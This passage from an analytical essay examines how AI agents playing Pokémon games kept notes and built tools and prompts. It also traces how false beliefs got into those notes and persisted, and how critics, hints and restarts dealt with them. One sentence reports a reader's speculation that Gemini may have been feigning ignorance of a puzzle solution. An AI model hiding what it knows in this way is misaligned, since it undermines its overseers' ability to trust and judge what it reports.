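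Gemini's attempt to automate another menu during the Yellow Legacy run went badly. On 29 August 2025, Gemini was trying to reach the Power Plant using Fly, a move that carries the player to a place already visited. In the team menu, it kept moving the cursor past the Pokémon it was trying to select. To fix this, it deleted an older menu tool, wrote a new one called fly_menu_navigator, and recorded in its lasting notes that it must use the new tool and trust its output.

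The new tool never ran. The harness ran this kind of tool only if Gemini put the word "tool" in its reply's list of buttons to press. Gemini put "Down" there instead, because it expected to scroll down a list of towns. The harness pressed Down and ignored the rest of the request. Gemini took "Down" to be the tool's answer and sent the same request 842 times.

The episode lasted 1,003 steps, or about three and a half hours. Partway through, Gemini wrote a self-assessment in which it named confirmation bias as a risk and said it was testing its assumption about the Power Plant. Then it called the tool again. It gave up only when it noticed that the cursor was back on Lavender Town, where it had started, and concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list. The game never lets the player fly there. The list has only about a dozen places, so if the presses registered, the cursor must have cycled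 through it dozens of times before Gemini noticed.

Gemini could have found the mistake by checking whether the tool had run, but its own note discouraged this. It was also unlikely to write a replacement so late. Karten and colleagues found that Gemini created most of its tools within 50 to 200 steps of meeting a new obstacle. After more than 500 steps stuck, it stopped creating tools and repeated what it was already doing.

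### The Goldenrod table

In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini used the notepad to work through a puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground, a set of passages beneath a city. Switches there open and close shutters, and the player has to find a setting that opens the way through. Gemini wrote a truth table listing the possible switch settings and what each one does to the shutters.

This kind of record suits a model that regularly loses its history. Suppose Gemini tries a setting, sees one shutter open and another close, and then has its context reset. If its summary records only that it has been testing switches, it has to start again. With the table, it can see which settings it has tested and use the results to choose the next one. Gemini came up with the table unprompted.

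Even so, Gemini spent days on the puzzle. Karten and colleagues blame an assumption that Gemini did not check. A nearby character gives a hint after the player fights them, but Gemini did not stay to hear it. In Crystal, the shutters also depend on the order in which the player uses the switches, so a table that lists only the switches' positions would be incomplete. The format kept Gemini's results organized but could not show that a column for this order was missing.

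Gemini probably knew the solution to the shutter puzzle from its training. In the system prompt for the Crystal run, Zhang told it to rely on what it observed, since its memories of Pokémon might be wrong or come from a different version of the game. According to passages that readers quoted from his post, *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang asked the model about the shutters several times outside the game, and it gave the correct solution much more often than not. He concluded that the instruction had suppressed this knowledge and made Gemini work out the puzzle for itself.

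Some of those readers doubted this, since an instruction cannot remove anything from a trained model. One suggested that Gemini might be acting as if it did not know. Another proposed changing the solution in the game's code to see whether Gemini could still find it, which would be a good test. But Gemini was stuck for days, which probably would not have happened if it had been following an answer it already knew. This makes it more likely that at least part of the table came from testing.

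### Operation Zombie Phoenix

Crystal's last opponent is Red, the hero of the earlier games, who has a very strong team. For this fight, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a plan in several stages and named it Operation Zombie Phoenix. The name suggests that the plan involved using items to revive fainted Pokémon.

The battle took seven hours, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. The 17-day run averaged roughly one step per minute, so the battle probably lasted around 400 steps. If the harness still summarised every 100 steps, it cut Gemini's history about four times during the battle. A named plan with numbered stages is easy to keep through such cuts because, if the full plan is stored somewhere, a summary need only give the plan's name and the current stage.

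Gemini also had to adjust during the fight. It calculated damage in its battles, accounting for the opponent's stats and the effects of weather. It estimated the opponent's remaining health from the screen because the harness did not supply it. The plan guided Gemini over several hours, but it chose each move using information only a few seconds old. Gemini won on the first attempt.

Karten and colleagues present the plan as an example of a model developing its own strategy during play. That seems fair, but it happened in only one battle, and nobody knows whether Gemini would have won without the plan.

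### One battle prompt, fourteen versions

In Yellow Legacy, Gemini wrote an agent called battle_strategist_agent to advise it in fights. Gemini kept losing to the Elite Four and the Champion, and it revised the agent's prompt repeatedly over more than 22,000 steps. Karten and colleagues extracted 14 versions and drew each one as a flow chart.

| Step | What Gemini changed |
|---|---|
| 138,119 | starting point: a long chain of survival checks, which could veto a move |
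| 138,914 to 138,925 | four rewrites within a dozen steps, the last one a minimal fallback |
| 139,085 | a compact new version |
| 141,323 to 147,516 | three larger versions, with checks on the current opponent, its health and the chance of a free turn |
| 151,441 | a bigger program that used the text on the screen and predictions |
| 153,601 | a "last-stand" version |
| 156,631 | a master agent that passed each decision to one of five named checks |
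| 159,079 and 160,511 | two wider versions of the master agent |

The researchers measured the number of points in each chart, the number of yes-or-no decisions, the longest chain and the largest number of branches from any one point. The prompt grew, Gemini cut it back, and it grew again in a different form. This looks a lot like how programmers add special cases until the code becomes unmanageable and then reorganise it.

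The last change makes practical sense because, in a long chain of vetoes, one early check can rule out the best move before the agent has considered anything else. A master agent can first identify the situation and then apply only the checks that matter. But the flow charts show only how Gemini organised its advice, and a well-organised prompt can still recommend the wrong move.

Gemini reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth attempt. The paper also lists 18 fights against Lorelei, the first member of the Elite Four, 20 against Bruno, 18 against Agatha and 19 against Lance. If these count individual fights, they cannot all be right, because the player must beat Lorelei to reach Bruno and restarts with Lorelei after a defeat. They still show that Gemini needed many attempts. Its prompt changed a lot between the early failures and the win, but Gemini may also have changed its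 team or had better luck, so the win alone does not prove that the final prompt was better.

A similar agent in Crystal, battle_advisor, went through ten versions between steps 30,242 and 36,217, while Gemini was attempting the Battle Tower, an optional series of fights with its own rules. At first the agent recommended which Pokémon to use against which opponent. Gemini then added rules about counterattacks, the choices the Tower allows and fatal weaknesses. Later versions gave each team member a role, let observed results override the agent's predictions and told it to calculate explicitly which Pokémon would move first.

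Many of these additions read like lessons from particular defeats. Each one identifies something the agent should check, which makes it more useful than a note such as "be careful in battle." Because the additions are in the agent's prompt rather than a general notepad, each new instance Gemini calls reads the battle rules without also reading about maps and switches.

### What the edit counts measure

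Karten and colleagues counted how often Gemini created, updated and deleted tools and agents in the Yellow Legacy run. They plot the three kinds of edit separately for every 2,000 steps but do not give overall totals in the text. Gemini kept making updates throughout the run, mostly to a few components for navigation and battles. A second chart covers the five components it changed most often.

The counts are fairly good evidence that, after first building its tools, Gemini kept going back to the ones for its two main problems, finding its way and winning fights.

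Quality is much harder to judge from these counts. A tool may have many updates because Gemini keeps improving it, because it keeps breaking, or because Gemini keeps reversing its own changes. The four rewrites of the battle prompt in a dozen steps could be rapid progress or confusion, and the count would be the same either way. A tool with no updates may be excellent or unused. Deletions have the same problem. Gemini deleted a menu tool to make room for fly_menu_navigator, then lost three and a half hours because of the replacement.

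The number of creations can also be misleading. In the paper's later experiments with automated editing, models never used most of the tools they had written. The Yellow Legacy counts also cover only tools and agents, so the chart would not change if Gemini wrote or corrected a false statement in its notepad.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the edit counts do not establish quality, and they point to the games Gemini finished. Finishing Yellow Legacy on hard mode shows that Gemini's tools were good enough when combined with the model's own knowledge, the harness's data and many retries. Measuring how much the revisions helped would require starting Gemini repeatedly in front of Lorelei with the same team and comparing its results under the first battle prompt with those under the last.

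## How false statements entered the notes and stayed there

Claude's mistake about the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City did little harm, because Claude soon tried the door and nothing happened. Other false entries delayed the models for hours, days or weeks, though many began as equally small mistakes. They lasted because the models acted on them in ways that never clearly tested them.

### From a guess to a fixed belief

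In an early run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days failing to board the S.S. Anne, the ship where the player obtains the move Cut. According to a developer who followed the stream, one reason was that Claude had read that it should walk "up the gangplank", so it wrote in its notes that it should press up near the ship. The way onto the ship is down the screen.

The error began when Claude wrote down a guess as if it were a fact. The text Claude had read mentioned the gangplank, but Claude only guessed that this meant pressing up on a map seen from above. The harness then loaded the note into one context after another, while the resets removed the text and the reasoning behind the guess. A few hours later, Claude couldn't tell from the note whether it had seen the way onto the ship, worked it out or remembered it from an online guide, though these sources deserve very different amounts of trust.

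Claude also used the note to choose what to try next. A player who thinks the entrance is above will keep looking there and will not try the one thing that would work.

Claude also learned little from failed attempts. Engadget points out that Claude gets no information between one screenshot and the next, so it does not see the character walk or hear the bump against a wall. If Claude presses up and the picture stays the same, the character may be one tile too far to the left, a text box may be open, or the game may have missed the press. Any of these could explain the failure without the note being wrong, so Claude can keep the note.

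When nothing clearly contradicted a statement, the models often wrote it down again in stronger terms. In *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills compares this to hill climbing, a search method that always takes the next step that looks better and can get stuck before it finds the best solution. Claude builds up a story that supports one action, and the results are so ambiguous that it never changes its mind. In the run Mills describes, Claude called a false belief about Route 4 "confirmed" and repeatedly let its whole team faint because of it.

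Strong wording can make a note harder to correct. In July 2026, the developer of the FireRed replication also ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same harness. *Further optimizing the vision-only harness* describes how Kimi K3 mistook the cone-shaped trees beside the road for steps it could climb and wrote that this knowledge was "hard-won, don't re-explore blindly". Nothing that later appeared on the screen led it to correct the mistake.

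Some false notes discourage the action that would disprove them. In an earlier run on that harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the model trusted this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 steps, until the developer abandoned the run. A model that believes such a note has little reason to try walking, and a single failed press can seem to confirm it.

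The models sometimes rejected reliable data to keep a belief. Claude once insisted that the Cerulean City gym was a different building, the Trashed House, and that the location data from the game's memory must be wrong. The developer who reported this had seen three models dispute the location label in a similar harness. They mostly stopped only after the developer added stern instructions saying that the label came straight from the game and was always right.

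### The southern wall of Cerulean City

Claude's first public run ended in Cerulean City. According to a viewer who followed the stream, its knowledge base was by then almost entirely false statements about its progress and how to advance. Claude kept searching the city's southern wall for a way through. The person running the stream said that some runs are just cursed and set up a poll on whether to reset the game.

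Claude had some reason to look south, because the next major stop, Vermilion City, is in that direction. But the player first has to go north across Nugget Bridge and help a Pokémon researcher called Bill. Until then, a policeman blocks the house that leads to the southern exit.

Engadget reports that one of Claude's more promising runs ended because Claude did not realise it had to talk to Bill. This was probably the same run, although accounts number the runs differently, perhaps because some include an earlier test. The run that ended over Bill had spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, and *Claude Plays Pokemon* gives that figure for the second run. Mills counts only streamed runs and says the first spent a little over three days in the cave, which matches. Mills also lists mistaken beliefs that Claude actually held, including that it needed to go south when it had to go north and that the bike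 shop connected different parts of the city.

The note with the wrong Pokémon Center probably comes from this run too, since it used the four-section dictionary that separate files had replaced by the second public run. Its plan still included Nugget Bridge, so Claude had the right direction in its notes when it arrived. Nobody seems to have published later versions of the note. Claude may have deleted the Nugget Bridge line, marked it as done, or stopped acting on it.

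False statements about progress and about the route can support each other. If Claude's notes list everything north of the city as finished, going back there looks pointless and the southern wall looks like the obvious place to search. If Claude finds no gap in the wall, it can conclude that it has not found the right spot yet. Correcting only the belief about the wall would not help much, because Claude would still see no reason to visit Bill.

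Engadget and Mills confirm that Claude got stuck in a loop after Mt. Moon, and Engadget says this happened because Claude missed the conversation with Bill. But the claim that almost the whole knowledge base was false comes from one viewer, who could read Claude's reasoning and edits on the stream but did not publish a count of true and false entries.

### Gemini's search for TEA

Gemini's best-known false goal came from its training. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks a road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants TEA, an item that does not exist in the original games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Blue, but at several points it concluded that it needed TEA. It spent many hours looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard, according to the Google DeepMind report quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy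 Reality of Agent Building*.

Gemini's memory was accurate, but it came from the wrong version of the game. Gemini couldn't tell this from the guard's behavior, because he is thirsty and won't move in either version. Failing to find the TEA in one building was only weak evidence against the memory, since the item could be in the next. Buying a lemonade would have settled the matter, but Gemini had no reason to buy one while it believed the guard wanted TEA.

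Google DeepMind uses the term "context poisoning" for cases like this, where false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and keeps influencing what the agent does. The model can then keep pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals, and the damage can take a very long time to undo. In computer security, "poisoning" usually means that an attacker has planted bad data, but here the false information came from Gemini itself.

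The error is hard to correct because it appears in several places at once. Suppose Gemini makes finding TEA its primary goal. The search then appears in the next summary, and the critic, which reads the same context, may suggest where to look. If Gemini deletes the goal, it can read about the search in the summary and restore it. Google DeepMind attributes some of Gemini's fixations to the critic as well as the goals.

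The source does not say exactly how long the search for TEA lasted. At the first run's average pace of about 131 steps an hour, ten hours of searching would produce 13 new summaries and about 52 rounds of advice from the critic. Gemini would also have compressed its old summaries at least once. Each time, it could have noticed the mistake or copied it.

Poisoned context can make strange plans look sensible. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini suggests walking into a house and back out in the hope that a guard blocking an entrance will have moved.

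For the second Blue run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game and to ignore its prior knowledge of events, items and where Pokémon appear. Gemini then avoided several mistakes it had carried over from other games, which supports the idea that those mistakes came from training. The second run also used a finished harness and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the improvement. Google DeepMind thinks the instruction may also have hurt Gemini's play at a few critical points where prior knowledge would have been useful.

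Training knowledge does not always override what a model reads in the game. The developer who tested three models on one harness found that all of them knew Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, but they often mistook an assistant in Oak's laboratory for him and spent hundreds of steps trying to make the conversation work. The developer concluded that the models could not trust their own knowledge over the text in their context. This also fits the TEA case, because once Gemini had put TEA in its goals, the item was part of its context too, and Gemini trusted it as much as text from the game.

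### The key on the floor in Silph Co.

To get through Silph Co., the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Claude Opus 4.5 ruled out items on the ground as what it needed and rechecked the floors for weeks. It took 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 in the whole game up to that point, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

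Claude came across the key a few times. The harness attached a small text label showing whether an object was an item or a character, but Claude often missed the object or dismissed it as an unimportant character. A viewer who watched in the second week reported that Claude ignored other items too, even when it walked right next to them.

Here, too, the false belief kept Claude from making the observation that would have corrected it. The player has to pick up an item to find out what it is. Claude could search every floor carefully and still fail, because it had ruled out the only kind of object that mattered. If it then recorded a floor as searched, that note would be misleading, even though Claude had walked through every room.

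Claude may even have known where to look. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* mentions that later Claude models recalled from training that a key is on the fifth floor of Silph Co. It calls this the Secret Key, but that key is in the Cinnabar Mansion, so the one in Silph Co. is probably the Card Key.

Opus 4.5 eventually picked up the key on a routine trip, for no reason that viewers could identify. It does not seem to have corrected its mistaken assumption first.

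The only evidence for this case is what viewers saw. None of them quotes a note in which Claude wrote that its goal was not an item, so the belief may not have been in the notes at all. The history describes Opus 4.5 as the only Claude model that believed so firmly that items on the ground were worthless, which suggests a habit of that model. Claude could have formed the same opinion again after each reset. But some version of the belief was also likely in its notes or summaries, because the search lasted through hundreds of resets and Claude relied heavily on what it had written.

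### How rereading can strengthen a belief

A model can become more confident in a note simply by reading it again. Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose Claude sees a building and has no idea whether it is the Pokémon Center, so the odds are 1 to 1. It then notices a feature that is three times as likely on a Pokémon Center as on any other building. By Bayes' rule, this triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Claude then writes in its notes that the building is the Pokémon Center, although there is still a 25% chance that it isn't.

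When Claude reads this line after a reset, it gains no new evidence, because it wrote the line after seeing that feature and would have written it whether or not the building was really the Center. The odds should stay at 3 to 1 however often Claude reads the line. But if Claude treats each rereading as a new observation, as strong as the first, it triples the odds every time.

| What has happened | Correct odds | Odds if each rereading counts as new evidence |
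|---|---|---|
| Claude sees the feature | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| First rereading | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Second rereading | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Third rereading | 3 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Fourth rereading | 3 to 1 | 243 to 1 |

After four rereadings, Claude is more than 99% sure, although it has learned nothing since its first look.

The inflated odds also make the belief harder to give up. Suppose Claude has a test that succeeds half the time if the belief is true and never if it is false. Each failed test should then halve the odds. If the odds start at 3 to 1, two failures are enough to make the belief more likely false than true, but it takes eight if they start at 243 to 1.

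If Claude rereads the note between tests, it can become more confident that the passage exists even as it keeps failing at the southern wall. Each rereading triples the odds and each failure halves them, so the odds grow by half with every round.

No model did this arithmetic on the streams, and nobody has measured how much weight the models gave to a note they had already read. But the calculation shows why the missing source matters. If Claude had noted that it saw the feature once, from a distance, any later reader could have gone back to 3 to 1, which isn't possible from the conclusion alone.

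Kimi K3 did record some of this information in its second run. It marked some claims about the map as verified and some doubtful leads as unverified. But it also gave its false claim about the trees a confident label, so such labels help only if the model applies them correctly.

### Notes that drew the model back, and notes it did not use

Viewers of the early runs noticed that Claude tended to return to places its notes mentioned often. In Mt. Moon, it once reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then immediately decided to go back and check whether another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, led anywhere. This was a poor way to explore because the unfamiliar ladder was far more likely to lead somewhere new.

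According to one viewer, Claude also wrote many notes about its wrong ideas while it was stuck, but at most one when it finally did the right thing, because the solution then seemed easy. The places where it had wasted the most time therefore took up the most space in its notes. If Claude then chose its next destination from the places it had written about most, it would go back to where it had been stuck and write still more about it.

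Recording that something did not work often failed to help. One of Claude's notes on Mt. Moon recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier to the east. The note was correct, but Claude still tried the barrier again every time it saw it. The viewer who quoted this line thought this happened because Claude never gets impatient. After each reset, Claude returns to the wall without the frustration a child would feel after bumping into it twenty times.

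The wording may also have contributed. The note does not seem to give the barrier's position or length, so Claude could not be sure whether it had already tested the stretch of wall in front of it. Opus 4.6's later note about a wall on floor B1F did not have this problem.

Other negative notes were wrong, and Claude followed them. In Cerulean City, it marked the Trashed House as explored without having seen the back half, which contained the exit it needed. It then failed for days to find the way out of the city.

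Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote far more than it used. Viewers found that it took notes diligently but rarely seemed to consult them, and they guessed in the chat whether it would check them and which part it would use. Even in the first public run, when every prompt contained the whole knowledge base, Claude's reasoning didn't draw on most of it.

A model that ignores its notes benefits little from good ones but is also harmed less by bad ones. Opus 4.5 relied on its notes far more, and viewers found that one wrong assumption in them could delay it for days. The developer who compared three models thought OpenAI's o3 was the best at remembering what was in its context, and it made some of the most impressive starts, but it also held on to its own mistakes the longest. It once spent 800 steps and about $100 wrongly treating something as a Pokémon Center, and extra instructions didn't fix the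 problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing to call its earlier statements nonsense.

### Poor vision, long histories and repeated mistakes

The models could also have stayed wrong for reasons that have little to do with notes, most obviously poor vision. If Claude misreads the screen every time it looks, it will stay wrong even without a false note. Engadget calls poor vision one of the main reasons Claude struggled.

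Many false statements, including the one about the Pokémon Center, began because of poor vision. But poor vision cannot explain why Gemini searched for TEA, which was on its list of goals, because Gemini could play about as well without the screenshots.

Claude's expectations also affected what it saw. In the Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.5 could usually tell spin tiles from the green boxes on the floor, but it mixed them up when it thought it was close to its goal. It stood dozens of times at a spot where two spin tiles to its left were the only way forward, and it seemed to notice them fewer than five times. It was looking for an elevator to the right, and at different times it mistook a pair of tables and a grey wall for the elevator.

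Something similar happened at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. Opus 4.5 walked around the building for about four days, or 8,000 steps, looking for an open path. It correctly linked the move Cut to getting in, but it tried to cut through the roof, even though the tree it needed to cut was in plain view. It then left and completed the Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. The model's vision was the same on both visits, but its recent history and probably its notes had changed. It may also have been lucky the second time.

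Viewers disagree about whether Opus 4.5 and 4.6 failed to see the switches in Victory Road. In the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, one viewer wrote that Opus 4.6, and perhaps 4.5, could see that the tile looked different. By this viewer's account, Opus 4.6 sometimes guessed that it was a switch but often took it for decoration or for an item, which it had little interest in. If that is right, Opus 4.6 saw the evidence and dismissed it, much as Opus 4.5 had dismissed the key in Silph Co.

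A second possible cause is repetition within a long context. Once its context grew beyond about 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google DeepMind calls this observation anecdotal.

In one of Google's benchmarks, a model has to pick out the right item from a long text that contains eight similar ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 16% on texts of a million. The history of a Pokémon run is also full of similar items, such as repeated failed walks along a wall. A model that cannot tell them apart may not notice that it has already tried something. It may also copy the action that appears most often, which will be the one that has been failing.

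This could well have prolonged Gemini's search for TEA, and Google DeepMind considers the two problems closely related. It does not explain why Claude spent days walking along the southern wall in its first public run, because 30 messages of history could contain only a few minutes of that walking. Only the knowledge base and the summaries lasted long enough to keep Claude there, unless it kept coming up with the same wrong idea.

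That last possibility is the hardest to rule out. The models do not learn during a run, so a model that misunderstands a situation once will tend to misunderstand it the same way next time. One viewer with long experience of the Claude stream thought these tendencies mattered far more than anything in the notes. On this view, the false notes mostly record mistakes Claude would have made again anyway. This may well explain what happened at Silph Co.

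Someone could test whether a false line in the notes causes the model's errors by saving a run where the model is stuck, then restarting it several times with the line and several times with it deleted from every note and summary. If the model goes wrong just as often without the line, the notes are not the cause. There seems to be no published test of this kind on any of the three streams.

In Kimi K3's first run, a false line appeared in its notes after it had already recorded the facts correctly. Early in FireRed, the player fetches a parcel from a shop and delivers it to Professor Oak. *Further optimizing the vision-only harness* traces the error through the logs. Kimi K3 delivered the parcel at 21:02 and recorded the delivery in its notes. When it rewrote its page of notes 16 minutes later, it left out that line and again listed the errand as something to do.

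Resets soon removed the delivery from Kimi K3's history, and it walked back to the first town to do the errand again. It went in circles for about 470 steps, almost a quarter of the 2,000 the developer allowed, and lost its whole team to a weak Pidgey on the way.

The same page of notes listed a Pokédex, the electronic encyclopedia that Oak gives the player only after receiving the parcel, which was evidence that the errand was already done. Kimi K3 read both the errand and the Pokédex entry at every step but did not detect the contradiction.

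This was a single run, but the order of events in the logs makes the copying error by far the most likely cause of the detour. Poor vision did not put the errand back in the notes, and the history was far too short for the kind of repetition that affected Gemini. Kimi K3 was not repeating an old misunderstanding either, because it had earlier treated the errand as finished.

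## How errors in the notes were found and removed

Kimi K3 never noticed that two lines on its page of notes contradicted each other. A second reader might have noticed, and Hershey and Zhang both gave their models one, called the critic.

*Claude Plays Pokemon* reports that after every summary, Claude's critic searched the knowledge base for inconsistencies, outdated entries and missing details. This kind of review can catch mistakes such as a repeated errand, but a false belief about a road proved much harder to catch.

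### The critic and the road to Cerulean City

Mt. Moon divides Route 4 into a western side, which has a Pokémon Center, and an eastern side, which leads to Cerulean City. The player arrives on the western side and goes through the cave to reach the eastern one. The game calls both sides Route 4, so Claude could not tell from the name alone which side it was on.

During its second public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost its whole team inside the Mt. Moon cave, and the game returned it to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on the western side. Claude concluded, for no clear reason, that it had woken up beyond the cave, and it added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. According to Mills, the critic strongly supported this and told Claude that it should be able to go straight to Cerulean City.

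Claude then searched the western side for a road that did not exist. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it assumed it had gone the wrong way and let its team faint to get out. It wrote a file called mt_moon_blackout_strategy and used it while neglecting all its other files. Mills counted at least eight deliberate blackouts in a row, which would have cost Claude more than 99% of its money if it earned none in between. Claude celebrated each blackout because it woke up where it expected to.

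Gemini sometimes let its team faint on purpose too, when false information had spread through its goals and summaries.

The critic had little chance of finding Claude's mistake in the notes alone, because the main beliefs fitted together.

| What Claude believed | True? | Evidence outside the notes |
|---|---|---|
| It was on Route 4 | yes | the overlay |
| Route 4 leads to Cerulean City | only on the eastern side | game guides that Claude had seen in training |
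| It had cleared Mt. Moon | no | the history of play, in which it never reached the far exit |
| A blackout took it past the cave | no | the history of play, in which it had used the same Pokémon Center before entering |

A critic that reads only the notes can check them for contradictions. If two lines contradict each other, at least one must be false, though the critic may not be able to identify which. A lack of contradictions is very weak evidence that the notes are correct, because false statements can also be consistent with each other.

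Claude's coordinates could have shown which side of the mountain it was on. Column numbers on Route 4 rise from west to east, and Claude's note from Cerulean City put TM04, which is on the eastern side, at column 57. Claude's own column number was much lower, so a critic that knew these facts could have concluded that Claude was still west of the mountain.

After Claude had spent about 69 hours around Mt. Moon, the critic recognised that it was stuck in a loop, and Claude decided to go through the cave. One viewer had put the chance of Claude questioning its belief at basically zero. Viewers did not quote the critic's comment, so it is unclear whether the critic identified the false belief. Fainting on purpose eight times without reaching Cerulean City would be enough to show that Claude needed a new plan, even if the critic did not know which line in the notes was wrong.

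The critic also had many chances to detect the false belief. Claude averaged about 250 steps an hour, so if the harness still limited the history to 30 messages, the critic reviewed the notes roughly 600 to 1,100 times in those 69 hours. A critic can end a loop even if it is right only once in several hundred reviews, but it also helps keep the loop going if it endorses the false belief in many of the others.

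Mills concludes that this kind of error detection sometimes removes a mistake and sometimes makes it permanent. *Research Notes* reports a similar result with a critic that its author added to a basic version of Hershey's harness. The critic sometimes got the model out of silly loops, but it occasionally repeated a hallucination from the main conversation. The author thought the critic helped more than it hurt, but based this on watching the runs rather than measuring the effect.

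Zhang's critic was especially likely to repeat Gemini's mistakes because it read the same context. One of Mills's readers suggested asking a fresh instance of Claude, given almost no context, whether the current plan sounded good. That would probably have worked on Route 4, since the route through Mt. Moon to Cerulean City is in any guide to the game. It would be less useful against an error that comes from training, such as Gemini's search for TEA, because the fresh instance has the same training.

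A program can also detect loops by counting. In *Research Notes*, the harness recorded which tiles the model had visited and, if the model went too long without reporting progress, marked them all in blue to nudge it towards new places. This helped only slightly, because the model usually carried on with its own plan. Claude used the blue squares better once the prompt told it to perform a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up to try the next. It searched Viridian Forest fairly well this way, but lost confidence just short of the exit.

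Hershey had removed Claude's critic by the time Opus 4.7 finished Red. Newer Claude models notice much more often that they are repeating themselves, so they may no longer need one. However, there is no comparable run of Opus 4.7 with the critic, so it is unclear whether removing it helped, hurt or made no difference.

### Instructions about what to trust

Zhang told Gemini to play the second Blue run as a newcomer so that its memories of other Pokémon games wouldn't put false statements in the notes. This plausibly reduced those mistakes, but Gemini could still misread a screenshot or draw the wrong conclusion from a blackout.

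Claude's system prompt had contained a similar reminder from the start, to distrust what it knew about the game from training and use the knowledge base instead. Claude still came to believe there was a way around Mt. Moon. The reminder may even have made this belief harder to correct, because the knowledge base contained the error, and Claude's knowledge from training was one of the few sources of evidence that did not depend on its notes.

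A model might do better if told to treat its memories of the game as guesses and to test them when that takes little effort. Crossing Mt. Moon would have shown whether the road continued on the other side, and Claude had to cross it anyway.

Narrower instructions can help with particular mistakes. The models in *Research Notes* occasionally used permanent map labels to mark a random patch of ground as an entrance. One wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of steps. Stern wording in the prompt made such labels less common but did not remove the ones already on the map.

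Asking a model to check itself is less reliable. During the 1,003-step loop in the Fly menu, Gemini's self-assessment included the question of whether it could fly to the Power Plant, but Gemini took about 200 more steps to find out that it could not, according to the logs that Karten and colleagues quote.

Gemini did not question its assumption that its new menu tool was running. A checklist can remind a model to test its assumptions, but the model will test only those it knows it is making.

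### Hints and restarts

A developer can see things that neither the player nor the critic can, because he watches the stream and knows the game. In the first Blue run, Zhang gave Gemini one specific hint, which was about a bug in the Rocket Hideout. The player has to talk to a member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key, a bug that Nintendo fixed in the later game Yellow. A note that Gemini had already dealt with this character could have kept it from going back, and a review of the notes would not have caught the problem because the note would have been accurate.

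*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes how Zhang was also adjusting the harness during that run, so it is hard to tell which errors Gemini overcame by itself. For the second run, he wrote in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that he might wait weeks before considering Gemini truly stuck, and that he would then improve the harness and restart the run.

Restarting a run deletes all the notes, true and false, and all progress in the game, but it does not change the model's tendencies. After Claude's first public run ended at the southern wall of Cerulean City, Hershey improved the harness and started over. The next run got through Mt. Moon in about 69 hours instead of 78, but Claude invented the blackout strategy along the way. Mills thought the changes had helped a little overall but had caused new, unexpected problems. With only one run on each harness, the nine-hour difference could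 be luck.

*Research Notes* mentions a less drastic option for OpenAI's o3, which was especially unlikely to correct its own mistakes. The harness could wipe o3's context every 1,000 steps or so if it had not left its current location. The game would continue from the same point, so o3 would lose only what it had written and seen. It would have to rediscover anything true that it had learned there, but that might be worthwhile after 1,000 steps in one room.

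Sometimes a developer does best not to intervene. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that viewers often declared the run doomed and asked the developer to help, but Claude eventually stumbled on the solution. Its author thinks a person who played as badly would have given up long before.

Persistence works best when a single lucky action is enough, as it was in Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 finally picked up the Card Key. In Victory Road it needed a long series of correct boulder pushes towards switches it apparently could not see, and it never got through. Hershey reset the run when Opus 4.6 came out.

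### Leaving a problem and coming back

Opus 4.5 got into Erika's gym without a critic, a hint or a restart. It gave up after about 8,000 steps, returned more than 13,000 steps later, and almost immediately found the tree it had to cut. It spent about 9,000 of the steps in between on the spin tiles in the Rocket Hideout.

The long absence may have mattered less than a change in what Claude was looking for. At one point it walked past the tree because it was looking for an open path. A few minutes later, after it had given up on the path, it spotted the tree on the way back. This didn't require anything in its notes to go out of date.

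Opus 4.7 gave up sooner, which helped it in Silph Co. It had the Card Key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out where to use the key. It left to do something else and solved the problem when it came back.

But the same habit wasted time elsewhere. When Opus 4.7 had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves for human players. Claude did not need Flash because the harness already marked walkable tiles. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* includes a comment from a viewer who compared the step data and found that Opus 4.7 switched between dungeons more than earlier models. It spent many steps travelling back and forth between dungeons, several of which it could have solved in one go.

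Leaving does not help if the model comes straight back to try the same thing. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in Mt. Moon and escaped using Diglett, a Pokémon that can dig its way out of a cave. It then started again from the entrance with the same goal and got stuck again, repeating this more than 100 times.

Using Dig to leave Victory Road also resets the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 could not do this because it had thrown away the item that teaches the move, and one viewer thought this luck was important to its win. Another thought Dig would only have slowed it down, since Opus 4.7 already had good notes on the solutions and had solved each puzzle again several times without trouble. A model with accurate notes can leave without having to work everything out again when it returns.

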